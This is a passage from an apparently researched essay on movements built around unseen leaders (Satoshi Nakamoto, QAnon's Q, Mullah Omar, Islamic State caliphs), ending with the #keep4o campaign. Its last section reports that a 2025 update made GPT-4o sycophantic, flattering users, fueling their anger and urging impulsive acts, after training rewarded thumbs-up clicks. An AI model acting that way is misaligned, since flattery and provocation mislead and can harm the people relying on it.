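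Many early contributors also cared about a cause older than Satoshi. The Cypherpunks, a loose movement that began in the 1990s, wanted to use cryptography to protect people's privacy from governments and companies, and Satoshi gave them something they had been trying to build. Most of them carried on after Satoshi left, when a bitcoin cost about a dollar. If they had mainly been devoted to Satoshi, more of them should have drifted away. Their behavior is better explained by attachment to the system, with admiration for Satoshi as a secondary motive.

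However, Satoshi never tried very hard to win personal devotion. In one of the last known emails, Satoshi asked Andresen to stop presenting Bitcoin's founder as a mysterious figure and to give the other developers more credit. Bitcoin shows that an unseen stranger can start a lasting movement, but we don't know how much loyalty or sacrifice Satoshi could have won by asking for it.

### How absence helped

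Douglas Jackson, the publicly known founder of an earlier digital currency called e-gold, pleaded guilty in 2008 to charges that included conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors who wanted to stop Bitcoin had nobody comparable to charge and no central company to close.

Absence also protected Satoshi's reputation. A founder who stays in public for fifteen years may change his mind, quarrel with his supporters or embarrass them, but Satoshi's public record ends in 2011. Mellor, who read much of it, got the impression of "a calm, knowledgeable, collaborative, precise person". The technology writer Om Malik, quoted in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry* (Roberts, 2026), treats the anonymity as part of Bitcoin's architecture. Roberts adds that swindlers have used Satoshi's example as an excuse for hiding their own names.

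Satoshi's apparent restraint probably helps as well. About 1.1 million coins are attributed to Satoshi, and they were worth about $139 billion at the 2025 peak, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026). Followers can see on the public ledger that nearly all of these coins have never moved, but they can't tell why. Satoshi may be principled, or dead, or may have lost the keys.

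### How people test a claim to be Satoshi

When a founder is absent, an impostor can try to take their place. In theory, the real Satoshi could prove their identity in minutes by signing a new message with the private key to one of the earliest blocks, and anyone could check the signature.

Wright instead gave private demonstrations in London in 2016 to a few journalists and prominent Bitcoin figures, including Andresen, who had flown in overnight. Andresen wanted to take a signature away on his own USB stick and check it on his own laptop. Wright refused, and an assistant went out to buy a new laptop. By Mellor's estimate, Andresen had slept three or four of the previous 29 hours when he saw the signature pass the test and came away convinced.

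Wright then published what readers took to be a proof on his blog. Within hours, outsiders found that he had copied the signature from a 2009 transaction already on the public blockchain. Andresen later accepted that Wright might have tricked him, and the expert witnesses on both sides agreed that the private sessions would have been easy to fake. Wright's physical presence, which Satoshi lacked, helped him win over Andresen, Satoshi's chosen successor, for a while, but strangers who could examine the signature were much harder to fool.

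Hearn tried a different test over dinner that July, asking things he thought only Satoshi would know. For example, he asked why Satoshi had included an obscure option for signing payments. It was easy to work out what the option did but not what it was for, and Hearn thought Wright struggled to explain its purpose.

Wright was suing people as Bitcoin's creator, so the Crypto Open Patent Alliance, an industry group, asked the court to rule that he was not. Mellor considered the missing keys, technical mistakes that Satoshi would not have made, and documents that he found Wright had forged "on a grand scale". He also thought Wright's arrogance was at odds with Satoshi's writing. He ruled against Wright in March 2024. More than 1,100 people had by then asked for links to watch the trial remotely. Wright sued again, and Mellor found him in contempt of court. The High Court's *Crypto Open Patent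 Alliance -v- Wright (order)* suspended his prison sentence until December 20, 2026.

Since then, the best-known claims have come from people naming someone else as Satoshi. In October 2024, an HBO documentary named a Canadian developer, Peter Todd, who denied it. In April 2026, the New York Times reporter John Carreyrou named Adam Back, who also denied it. According to the news site Unchained, Carreyrou searched 134,308 posts from Cypherpunk mailing lists and found that Back shared 67 of Satoshi's 325 distinct hyphenation errors, nearly twice as many as the next candidate.

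Roberts (2026), in *The New York Times says it found Satoshi Nakamoto*, objects that many early Bitcoin enthusiasts shared Back's politics and interests, and that Carreyrou has to suppose that Back wrote both sides of his correspondence with Satoshi. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Is "Satoshi Nakamoto" Really Adam Back?*, found Carreyrou's article convincing but noted that it was "written to be convincing". Analysis of writing style has a poor record here, since different studies have picked different people and some have ranked Wright himself highly. None of the candidates has produced a signature.

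The list of Satoshi's coins is an inference. The researcher Sergio Demian Lerner noticed that a counter in many early blocks rose unusually fast, which suggested that one miner had produced them all. The list has 21,953 blocks, each of which earned 50 coins. Coins from four of these blocks moved in December 2026. *These Patoshi moves are probably not Satoshi* (Tomlin, 2026) examines the counters and argues that the four blocks probably belonged to another miner and were included in the list by mistake.

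### A dispute that Satoshi could settle

Bitcoin's followers now have to decide what to do with Satoshi's coins. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key, and the public keys for these coins are visible to everyone. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* reports that nine developers plan to draft defenses by the end of January. New types of signature can protect owners who move their coins, but only Satoshi can move these.

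Zhao Changpeng, founder of the exchange Binance, has proposed locking Satoshi's bitcoins so that thieves cannot take them, according to RedUSERS's *Quieren bloquear los bitcoins de Satoshi Nakamoto* (2026). Michael Saylor, whose company holds a large reserve of bitcoins, rejects a freeze. Another suggestion is to give the coins to miners. Star Xu, head of the exchange OKX, opposes this because it could damage trust in ownership, according to EconoTimes' *OKX CEO Rejects Giving Satoshi's Bitcoin to Miners in Upgrade Debate*.

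Satoshi could end much of this argument by moving the coins to a safer address. If Satoshi doesn't do so before there is a computer that can break the old keys, a thief could spend the coins and sign messages as Satoshi, and the real founder could no longer use those keys to prove their identity.

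## Q, the anonymous poster behind QAnon

Unlike Satoshi, who gave strangers a program they could test, Q told them about secret events they had no way to check, and still became the center of a movement. On October 28, 2017, someone using the name Q started a thread called "Calm before the Storm" on 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously. Q claimed to be a government insider with Q-level clearance, the US Department of Energy's name for access to top-secret material. The posts alleged that a ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers secretly controlled governments and that President Donald Trump planned to bring them to justice. The "Anon" in QAnon comes from "anons," which users of anonymous message boards call one another.

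### Short posts and a weak signature

Followers call Q's posts drops. For *The Gospel According to Q* (2021), Papasavva, Aliapoulios and colleagues collected drops from six websites where followers had archived them. They found 4,949 that at least five of the sites accepted as genuine. About a quarter had no text, or only links and images. Most of the rest were short sentences, questions, definitions or quotations, and ten drops included passages from the Declaration of Independence. The researchers ran the drops that had text through software that rates incoherence from 0 to 1, and 99 percent scored above 0.5.

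Q moved to a similar site, 8chan, in November 2017. When 8chan went offline in August 2019, Q posted nothing for three months, until the site returned as 8kun. Q could have posted somewhere else, but readers would have had trouble telling whether it was the same Q. On these boards, a user who wants to be recognizable enters a password, which the site turns into a string of characters called a tripcode. Two posts with the same tripcode should come from people who know the same password.

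A tripcode is much weaker proof of identity than a signature made with Satoshi's private key, because the people who run a board control the software that produces its tripcodes, and outsiders can guess the passwords. People cracked several of Q's passwords in March 2018, and two accounts with Q tripcodes then argued over which was real.

The followers who ran the archives responded by omitting the argument. Papasavva and colleagues found 299 posts under Q's tripcodes that none of the six archive sites had included, 247 of them from March 2018. Most followers read the drops on these sites rather than on the boards, so volunteers Q had not appointed decided which posts counted as Q's.

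### How followers decoded the drops

A drop might consist of some initials and a question about a politician's travels. Followers searched the news for something that fit, posted their interpretations and argued about them. By November 2020, the main board where they did this had more than 10.6 million posts, over 2,000 for every drop.

Decoding probably made some people more committed. After someone has given up her evenings to solve a puzzle, the answer feels like her own discovery, and other decoders may praise her for it. If she later decides that Q is a fraud, she also has to accept that her research was worthless. Decoders also learned from one another, as the churchgoers in Tanya Luhrmann's study learned from one another what to listen for.

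Most of Q's readers, though, mainly watched others decode, which makes them closer to an audience than to devoted followers. Papasavva and colleagues found that 20 percent of users wrote over 90 percent of the comments in QAnon forums on Reddit. These figures don't show whether the keenest decoders were also the people who later sacrificed the most.

Decoding also protected Q's credibility when predictions failed. One of the first drops implied that the police were about to arrest Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent in the 2016 election, but they never did. Q later wrote that "disinformation is necessary," so followers could treat a failed prediction as a trick to mislead the enemy. They could also decide that they had misread a vague drop and try again.

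Meanwhile, Q's followers collected successes. In January 2018, an anonymous user asked Q to get Trump to say "tip top" in a speech. Trump said it at an Easter event in April, and followers celebrated this as proof, although he had used similar phrases before. Q's followers searched so hard for miracles that they found some without much help from Q, whereas Weber's prophets had to work their own.

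### Who carried the drops to a larger public

Very few Americans read 4chan. Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, recount that NBC reporters traced the movement's success to three people: Tracy Diaz, who made YouTube videos, and Paul Furber and Coleman Rogers, who were active on the boards. They and others explained Q's posts on more popular sites. Reddit banned the first big QAnon forum in March 2018 for inciting violence, but within seven weeks a second forum had more posts than the first. Reddit banned that one in September, and QAnon activity then fell sharply on the site but continued elsewhere.

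*No Calm in The Storm* (2021) counts 29 sites that archived drops, 196 that offered QAnon news and research, and 23 that sold merchandise, produced entertainment or made money from the theory in other ways. One archive had the drops in nine languages. Some of these intermediaries must have been believers and others were in it for the money, but they all gave Q publicity that Q did not have to organize.

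Q wrote the drops and claimed the secret access that made them worth reading. Followers archived the drops and did most of the interpreting and nearly all of the recruiting. Earlier 4chan posters, including one known as FBIAnon in 2016, had also claimed inside knowledge, but no comparable movement formed around them. Q may have done better because promoters took up the drops within days, or because the drops left readers more to do.

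### Who wrote the drops

Several researchers have tried to identify Q by writing style. The company OrphAnalytics analyzed 4,952 of Q's posts with software whose workings it has not disclosed, and concluded that two people had probably written them, one after the other.

Cafiero and Camps used a method that others can inspect. They gathered texts by 13 people whom journalists or followers had linked to Q, and trained a program to tell these writers apart by how often they used particular sequences of three characters, such as the "nyb" in "anybody." Such patterns are hard to disguise because writers rarely think about them. On samples left out of its training, the program picked the right author about 98 percent of the time. The researchers then went through the drops in order, 1,000 words at a time, moving forward 200 words at each step, to see whose writing each stretch most resembled.

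Ron Watkins, an administrator of 8chan, was the best match from soon after Q moved to that site. Furber was the best match for the earlier weeks on 4chan, but he lost that lead when Cafiero and Camps removed a book he had written and other material unlike his posts from the training texts. They trust the result with the book included more, because without it the program recognized Furber mainly by his swearing and racist insults. Watkins and Furber have both denied being Q.

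The program compares only 13 candidates, so it would miss any other author. Its 98 percent accuracy was also measured on the candidates' known writing, which is very different from the drops. Papasavva and colleagues compared features such as post length across tripcodes and also found signs of more than one author. But the clearest change they found came with the move to 8kun in November 2019, nearly two years after the one Cafiero and Camps found. A pseudonymous researcher cited by Cafiero and Camps found that Q's original photographs all came from the same camera, which suggests one person throughout. A change of author is likely, but the date is uncertain.

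If someone did take over the name, most followers either did not notice or did not care. Furber announced that a certain drop was the last authentic one, but the movement kept growing. Its members seem to have been loyal to the role of the insider who knows Trump's plan, and anyone with the right password could play that role. This resembles Weber's charisma of office, except that Q's readers, unlike Catholics with a new priest, thought they were still hearing from the same source. A leader they had met would have been harder to replace without their noticing.

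### How many people believed in QAnon

Estimates of how many people believe in QAnon depend heavily on what they are asked. Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, in *Who Supports QAnon?*, asked people directly whether they were believers. Djupe and Burge (2020) asked how warmly people felt about QAnon, and separately whether they agreed with a version of its central claim. PRRI, which polls Americans about religion and politics, classifies people as QAnon believers by their responses to three statements. It reports its highest result in *PRRI's 2023 AVS Presentation*.

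| Test of belief | Date | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with "I am a believer in QAnon" | October 2020 | 7% | Enders and colleagues |
| Rates QAnon at 50 or more out of 100 | 2020 | 27% | Djupe and Burge |
| Agrees with a statement linking the "upper reaches of government" to trafficking and other crimes | 2020 | Almost 60% | Djupe and Burge |
| Counts as a believer from answers about three statements | September 2023 | 23% | PRRI |

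The higher figures include many people who had no interest in Q. Djupe and Burge noticed a cluster of ratings at exactly 50, probably from people who did not know what QAnon was. PRRI asks whether people agree that Satan-worshipping pedophiles control the government, media and finance, that a "storm" will soon sweep away the elites, and that patriots may have to use violence to save the country. None of these statements mentions QAnon, and PRRI's research director told Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, that a person can count as a believer without agreeing with all three. In *Trump's Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* (PRRI, 2025), 12 percent of Democrats agreed with the statement about violence, though few of them are likely to have believed Q's claims about Trump.

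The best of these estimates is that 7 percent identified with the movement, which would be about 18 million adults, although agreeing with a pollster takes no commitment. Enders and colleagues also found that most Americans disliked QAnon and that support did not grow between 2018 and 2020. In June 2020, Floridians rated it only two points higher, on average, than the Cuban dictator Fidel Castro. The researchers suggest that support may be more intense than widespread.

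### What followers gave up

Some followers took serious risks. *QAnon Offenders in the United States* (Jensen and Kane, 2021) counted 101 who had allegedly committed ideologically motivated crimes by September 22, 2021. Of these, 61 took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, when Trump's supporters tried to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election. Two others allegedly committed their crimes in 2016, before Q existed, because of an earlier conspiracy theory called Pizzagate. The remaining 38 allegedly committed other crimes after Q started posting.

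*University of Maryland's New Report Details Extremist Group Proud Boys' Leading Role* later found that 77 of the people charged over January 6, about one in ten, had expressed support for QAnon. Others may have kept their support private. At least two followers died that day, according to *Good Morning America's QAnon emerges as recurring theme of criminal cases*. One was Rosanne Boyland, 34, who had only recently started following the theories online.

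The 101 alleged offenders amount to about one for every 180,000 of the 18 million self-described believers. Jensen, quoted by the University of Maryland, calls this a "low base rate of offense," and it is common in such movements. The gap is far larger than the one between members and donors in the Save Darfur Cause, but breaking the law also demands far more of a follower than giving ten dollars.

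It is also unclear how many of these people were acting for Q. Enders and colleagues note that many of the violent supporters appear to have had psychological motives unrelated to parties or ideologies. Papasavva and colleagues found that the drops rarely contained direct threats and scored about half as high for threatening language as ordinary posts on 4chan's politics board. Q stopped posting about a month before the attack on the Capitol and never ordered it. The crimes show that a few readers would risk prison over a story Q told, but not whether Q could have directed them.

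Most of the accused had a crowd around them. The January 6 attack followed a rally at which Trump spoke, so it had the physical gathering, common focus and shared anger that Collins thinks people need. A strict version of his theory does not explain the other crimes as easily. In June 2018, Matthew Wright, acting without a crowd, blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armored truck and demanded that the government release a report that followers expected to expose their enemies. He went to prison.

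Many more followers made smaller sacrifices. In 2020, at least 25 candidates with direct links to QAnon were on the ballot for the US House of Representatives, according to Papasavva and colleagues, and at least two people who had publicly supported the movement won seats. Other followers became estranged from relatives or friends. The scholar Jeffrey Kaplan, cited by Cafiero and Camps, compares the theory's effect on believers' social lives to that of converting to a cult. QAnonCasualties, a Reddit forum for relatives, had more than 100,000 members in 2021. Many members were probably only curious, and the posts usually give only the relative's side, so we can't tell from the forum's size how many families broke up.

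Estrangement is a real loss, but believers don't always choose it as a sacrifice. A husband may leave because he is tired of hearing about Q. Estrangement may still strengthen belief by removing the outsiders who, in Lofland and Stark's account, might have objected.

### How much Q owed to Donald Trump

The hero of Q's story was Trump, who held rallies, led a political party and appeared on television every day, so Q did not have to build loyalty from nothing. Followers who had met online could also find one another at Trump's events. Reporters noticed a large group with Q signs and shirts at his rally in Tampa in July 2018. In QAnon, an unseen messenger vouched for a visible leader, the reverse of the arrangement in the early American Unification Church.

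Q also found people who were ready to listen. In *Niskanen Center's Conspiracy Beliefs are Not Increasing nor Exclusive to the Right* (2021), the political scientist Joseph Uscinski argues that Trump mobilized people who already thought in terms of conspiracies. Uscinski and Enders (2021) show in *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon* that many people outside the movement also have exaggerated fears about child trafficking.

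However, enthusiasm for Trump's party does not fully explain support for QAnon. In the polls that Enders and colleagues analyzed, people who felt warmest toward the major parties were the least likely to support QAnon. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, strong partisans on either side rated it at most five points higher than independents did. People who scored highest on a combined measure of narcissism, psychopathy and a manipulative outlook rated it 23 points higher than those who scored lowest. Tens of millions of people voted for Trump without identifying with QAnon, so something besides loyalty to him must explain why some people identified with it.

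Before the 2020 election, Trump's campaign tried to keep QAnon clothes and signs out of his rallies, according to Sommer's *Even QAnon Hates Trump Now* (2026). In June 2026, his administration used QAnon slogans and a fake Q post to promote executive orders on quantum computing. This infuriated several prominent believers, who were already angry that Trump had tried to block the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had not arrested the people Q accused. The QAnon promoter Liz Crokin complained that believers' lives had been destroyed while Trump did nothing.

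In 2025, however, *PRRI's Americans' Views on the Epstein Files* found that 39 percent of QAnon believers approved of how Trump was handling the files, compared with 16 percent of people who rejected QAnon's claims. PRRI suggests that many believers interpret his actions to fit their view of him. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, or the promoters Sommer quotes may be unusual. Either way, some well-known followers have now turned against Trump, whom Q told them to trust, which would be odd if Q's appeal had come only from Trump's popularity.

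Trump's role still makes QAnon weaker evidence than Bitcoin that an unseen stranger can start a movement from nothing. It is better evidence that one can attach new beliefs and tasks to people's existing loyalty to a public figure.

### What happened when Q stopped posting

Q stopped posting on December 8, 2020. Followers expected Trump to have his enemies arrested before Biden took office on January 20, and when he did not, some followers gave up. Ron Watkins, writing under his own name, told his readers to "go back to our lives." Other followers chose a new date in March.

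Intermediaries soon had even more freedom. In November 2021, hundreds of people gathered in Dallas, where President John F. Kennedy was assassinated, because a promoter named Michael Protzman had led them to expect the return of Kennedy's son, who died in 1999. Some left their families and stayed for months. Asked in 2018 whether the younger Kennedy was alive, Q had answered no. Protzman's followers could meet him in person, and they gave up more for him than most people ever gave up for Q.

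Posts under Q's tripcode resumed on 8kun in June 2022, beginning with "Shall we play a game once more?", and a few more followed that year. PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* reports that the share of Americans who counted as believers had risen from 14 percent in March 2021 to 18 percent in March 2022, while Q was silent. PRRI's survey statements do not mention Q, so the increase shows that the ideas could spread without new posts, not that Q personally was gaining followers.

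In *The Battle According to Q*, published in a Catholic magazine, Collmer (2026) describes the drops as encouragement before a spiritual battle and argues that their message still holds six years after the last of them, a count that leaves out the posts of 2022. *QAnon fanatics prepare wild scheme to create a 'sanctuary' for children* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that a group of adherents has raised $1.6 million to turn a former women's prison in California into a refuge for trafficked children. The donors may care more about children than about Q, but years after Q stopped telling the story, they are paying to act on something Q helped to spread.

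## Mullah Omar and the Islamic State's unseen leaders

Mullah Omar, who had led the Afghan Taliban since the 1990s, died in April 2013, but statements in his name kept appearing until July 2015, and the group's fighters kept following him. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, has announced a series of leaders since 2019 under assumed names and told the public very little about them. Members of both groups risk their lives, which very few followers of Satoshi or Q have done. But both groups already had fighters and commanders when their leaders disappeared from view.

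### How Omar became a name

Omar gained his authority in public. In April 1996, religious scholars from across Afghanistan gathered in Kandahar and gave him the title *amir ul-momenin*, commander of the faithful. He appeared before a large crowd wearing a cloak that Afghans believe belonged to the Prophet Muhammad.

Mullah Omar was not an inspiring speaker. In *From Mullah Omar to Mansur*, Ruttig (2015) recalls meeting him for almost three hours in 2000 as a United Nations official. Omar talked in circles, and Ruttig was struck by his "total lack of the charisma" that reporters had described. Ruttig thinks a simple, pious man suited Afghans who had had enough of charismatic warlords. Omar could still have charisma in Weber's sense, which depends on what followers recognize. But much of his authority came from the title and the ceremony, neither of which required him to keep appearing.

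After the Taliban lost power in late 2001, outsiders never heard directly from Omar again, apart from one 2007 recording that an Afghan journalist says he has. Omar appointed two deputies around 2005, and they rebuilt the movement. From 2009, most of the Taliban's own leaders seem to have been unable to reach him. By the time he died, they had been running a war without him for years.

### What commanders knew

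The Taliban later admitted that several members of their leadership council and some religious scholars had decided to hide the death. They kept the secret to "very few colleagues", according to the statement quoted in Dawn's *Afghan Taliban admit covering up Mullah Omar's death*. These insiders shared control over the use of Omar's name. Strategic Study India's *The Internal Struggle Behind the Announcement of Mullah Omar's Death* (2015) describes an unwritten agreement in the council that restricted which policies its members could promote in his name.

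Akhtar Mansour, by then Omar's deputy, broke the agreement in July 2015 with a holiday message that endorsed peace talks. The Lowy Institute's *Mullah Omar dead* explains that the message smoothed over an argument between the Taliban's office in Qatar and its leaders in Pakistan. Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, thanked Omar by name for the message.

Most field commanders did not know the secret, but they had reasons to be suspicious. Ruttig reports that some asked the council why Omar no longer spoke to them directly. In November 2014, a statement in the name of an allied Uzbek group's leader came close to withdrawing the group's oath of allegiance to Omar. But the truth was hard to establish from outside, and a month later the head of Afghan intelligence said he thought Omar was probably living in Karachi.

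A commander who kept fighting in 2014 may have believed that Omar was alive and been loyal to a man he had not heard from in over a decade. Or he may have had doubts, found it convenient not to press them, and been loyal to the movement while using Omar's name as everyone else did. Both kinds of commander probably existed, but nobody surveyed them.

Omar's name did help keep commanders loyal. Aboard the Democracy Train's *Afghan War's Convenient Myth* calls it a "talisman against defection" and reports that some commanders who left in the year before his death was announced cited growing evidence that he had died. That may have been their real reason, or they may have wanted a respectable excuse, since an oath to a man ends when he dies.

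### What the admission cost the Taliban

News of Omar's death came out through the Facebook page of an obscure splinter group. The Taliban confirmed it on July 30, 2015, and soon announced Mansour as the new commander of the faithful. A month later, they gave the date of death in a passage that RFE/RL found buried in a biography of Mansour.

Many insurgents accused the leadership of deceiving them. According to NDTV, Omar's son and brother refused to pledge allegiance to Mansour and said his selection had been rushed and biased. *Death of Mullah Omar Leaves Taliban at Crossroads* recounts that the head of the Qatar office left within days and called the cover-up and the choice of Mansour mistakes. Other members defected to the Islamic State.

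Ruttig wrote at the time that the deception left Mansour and his colleagues "looking like liars or tricksters", and that the movement could easily break into factions. It lost members, but most of it held together. A US drone strike killed Mansour in 2016, one of his deputies succeeded him, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

Ruttig's account of the movement suggests why it survived. Local commanders made their own tactical decisions and needed few orders from Omar. His title marked them as being on the same side and gave religious backing to the council's decisions. Once the council could transfer the title, a commander who felt cheated still had his men, territory and enemies.

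This fits Weber's expectation that an absent leader's movement can last if intermediaries take over the leader's authority. It also shows a danger for followers, who couldn't verify that a message was really from Omar because they had no equivalent of Satoshi's cryptographic key.

### Caliphs with assumed names

The Islamic State calls its leader the caliph, meaning the successor to Muhammad as ruler of all Muslims. It introduced the first one, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, with care. A scholar in the group published his biography in 2013, and Baghdadi gave a filmed sermon in a Mosul mosque in July 2014. He killed himself during a US raid in October 2019. *Caliphs of the Shadows* (Al-Tamimi, 2023) describes what outsiders know about his successors.

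| Assumed name | Announced | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Ibrahim al-Hashimi al-Qurashi | October 2019 | Died in a US raid in February 2022 |
| Abu al-Hasan al-Hashimi al-Qurashi | March 2022 | Died in southern Syria, probably in October 2022 |
| Abu al-Husayn al-Husayni al-Qurashi | November 2022 | Died in Syria in 2023, in disputed circumstances |
| Abu Hafs al-Hashimi al-Qurashi | August 2023 | Leader as of February 2026, identity disputed |

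The first three made no speeches and appeared in no videos. Defectors and prisoners helped outsiders identify Abu Ibrahim, but much less is known about the next two. Al-Tamimi thinks the Syrian militiamen who killed Abu al-Hasan probably didn't know who he was.

The United Nations' *Twenty-second report of the Secretary-General on the threat posed by ISIL (Da'esh)* (2026) records that governments still disagree about who Abu Hafs is. Some think he is Abdulqadir Mumin, who heads the group's East African office. UN monitors suggested in the *Letter dated 21 July 2025* (2025) that the group may be hiding his identity to protect him, or to avoid questions about his legitimacy.

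Rivals had been asking those questions since 2019. Jihadica's *Caliph Incognito*, by the scholar Cole Bunzel, describes two essays by former supporters who ridiculed Abu Ibrahim within days of his appointment. One, writing as Nasih Amin, called him "an unknown nobody" and asked how Muslims could tell whether he was qualified. He quoted the medieval scholar Ibn Taymiyya, who held that Muhammad had told people to obey leaders who exist and are known. Ibn Taymiyya was attacking the Shia belief in an imam who disappeared in the tenth century, so quoting him likened the Islamic State's followers to the Shia, whom the group kills as heretics. Both essayists added that the caliph no longer had a state to rule.

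The Islamic State's supporters had an answer from another medieval scholar, al-Mawardi. He wrote that the community must learn that a caliph has the right qualities, but that only the men who choose him need to know his name and face. In 2023, the group's spokesman cited authorities who held that Muslims need not pledge allegiance in person. Such doctrine lets believers regard an unseen leader as permissible, but it requires them to trust the electors, who are also anonymous.

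The Islamic State also dealt with its leaders' deaths differently from the Taliban. In a 2022 editorial, it pointed out that it could have gone on using Abu al-Hasan's name after he died. Instead, it announced his death and named a successor, and reminded readers that three of the first four caliphs after Muhammad had also died violently.

### What the pledges show

Allegiance to a caliph is personal, so members must renew it each time the leader changes. Every succession therefore gives the group's affiliates abroad a chance to leave, but they have mostly stayed. The Program on Extremism's *The Islamic State's Second Global Pledge Campaign* (2022) found that, within a week of Abu al-Hasan's announcement as caliph, the group's media had published two dozen photo reports of pledges from twelve provinces, the group's term for its regional branches. Later videos included fighters in the Philippines.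 Al-Tamimi found similar campaigns for the next two caliphs and little sign that the group was breaking up.

These pictures are propaganda and leave out any fighter who stayed away from the ceremony, so they cannot show how many members cared who the caliph was. But the group could not easily have hidden the loss of a whole affiliate, because governments and al-Qaeda, its main jihadist rival, would have been glad to publicize it.

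Bunzel had predicted that an unknown caliph would probably not inspire the loyalty and enthusiasm that Baghdadi had. He may have been right, but it may not have mattered much. The deputies ran the group under a caliph whose name made it a caliphate. Al-Tamimi quotes a 2023 UN report that found the overall leader had become "less relevant to the group's functioning". By contrast, UN monitors called the death of a deputy leader in March 2025 a major setback. When a joint Nigerian and US operation killed another deputy in May 2026, the UN expected his death to hurt coordination between affiliates, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026).

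The affiliates have their own commanders, money and local quarrels. Some governments estimated in 2025 that the most active one, in West Africa, had between 8,000 and 12,000 members. UN monitors noted that some lower-level fighters in the Islamic State and al-Qaeda "hold their affiliations lightly" and cooperate with each other. A man who dies fighting for the West African branch may have sacrificed himself for the men beside him, and the pledge to Abu Hafs may have added little to his willingness to do so.

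### Plotters guided by people they never met

Another group of followers had less of this local support. From about 2014, Islamic State members in Syria and elsewhere used social media and private messages to encourage people in other countries to carry out attacks. HSToday defines such plots as those in which the attackers had sustained online guidance but no physical connection to the group, such as past training with it. It traces the category to the researchers Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser, who described it in 2015.

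*The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) examined 38 plots and attacks in the United States that the Islamic State had inspired over three years. At least eight of them, or 21 percent, involved an online guide. Including other kinds of cases, such as help with travel to Syria, the paper found 14 cases involving 19 people in the country. An analysis in Lawfare counted 57 remotely directed plots between 2014 and 2020, and the number fell steeply after 2016.

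Recruits trusted their guides partly because the guides stayed in touch, answered doubts and told them that they were doing the right thing. The guides also had status: Hughes explains that American jihadists used to look to well-known extremist preachers for religious approval, but could now get it from fighters who had become "rock-star" figures by living in the caliphate. A recruit did not have to meet a guide to believe that the guide had given up a comfortable life for the cause. One of the researchers told the news agency AFP, in Rappler's *Study*, that the guides seemed to work largely without direction from the group's leaders, which left much of the persuading to them.

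Many of these plots failed, but the totals combine plots that were carried out with plots that were not, so they do not give a failure rate. In one American case, Emanuel Lutchman had already praised the Islamic State online when the FBI noticed him. A guide abroad encouraged him, but the other three members of his supposed cell were FBI informants, who gave him $40 for supplies he could not afford. Other plots ended in murder, including one in July 2016 in which two young men killed a priest in a church in Normandy. A French court later convicted their online guide, Rachid Kassim, in his absence.

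Researchers learn about such cases largely from prosecutions, which leave out everyone who stopped replying to a guide. Guides may have approached many people for each one who agreed. Like the crimes of QAnon adherents, these cases show that some people will risk prison or death after mostly online contact, but they don't show that an unseen stranger can reliably persuade people to do so.

They still count against the strictest reading of Collins, that people who never gather will rarely take serious risks. Lutchman is a less clear exception than he first appears, because he met his supposed comrades in person. The FBI had unintentionally given him the companions that Collins and McAdam would expect a recruit to need.

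A guide who replies at any hour to one isolated person is also the closest human parallel to a chatbot in these cases. But a guide could point to an army, a territory and, until 2019, a caliph whom people had seen on video. Plots fell after 2016 while the Islamic State was losing its territory, which fits the idea that guides owed much of their appeal to that territory. Better policing, the deaths of prominent guides and the removal of accounts could also explain the fall.

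### What an absent leader can inherit

Omar and the later caliphs each held an office that followers already respected. They also had religious arguments for obedience and armed organizations that could pay loyal members and punish others. Messengers could carry their words, or claim to. In 2015, two years after Omar's death, someone who had met with Taliban members said that a relative of Omar's was still passing information to him. Most fighters also served alongside people they knew, so leaving meant abandoning friends as well as a leader.

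With this much help, a following can continue after its leader is no longer seen or heard, and even after the leader dies. These organizations also kept recruiting. Security Council Report notes that the Islamic State's branch in the Sahel expanded into Nigeria in 2026, partly by taking in people linked to a local armed group. These recruits joined through commanders they could meet, though they had never seen the caliph they came to serve.

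An unseen stranger would start with none of this. The stranger could try to take over an existing organization, as Mansour's circle did using Omar's name, but Mansour was already the deputy leader and knew the other men who had to keep the secret. Someone without that position would have to win over the first intermediaries by other means. Satoshi did so with working software, and Q with a story about a president people already admired. Neither had to persuade those intermediaries to fight.

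## The campaign by ChatGPT users to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. When OpenAI removed it, users protested until the company brought it back. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, and some users are still campaigning for its return under the hashtag #keep4o. Their cause is the model itself, whereas Satoshi and Q gave their followers a cause larger than either figure.

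### How GPT-4o changed in the spring of 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 with a demonstration in which it spoke, let people interrupt it and laughed at their jokes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her" that day, the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

In spring 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more personal. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a March 27 update after which early testers thought the model better understood what they meant but had not spelled out. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company expanded ChatGPT's memory on April 10. ChatGPT had previously kept only details that users asked it to save, but now it could draw on all their past conversations, so someone who had confided in it for months could get answers that reflected what they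 had told it.

Another update, which reached all users on April 25, made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too quick to agree with people and flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

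Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, after finding that it also fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

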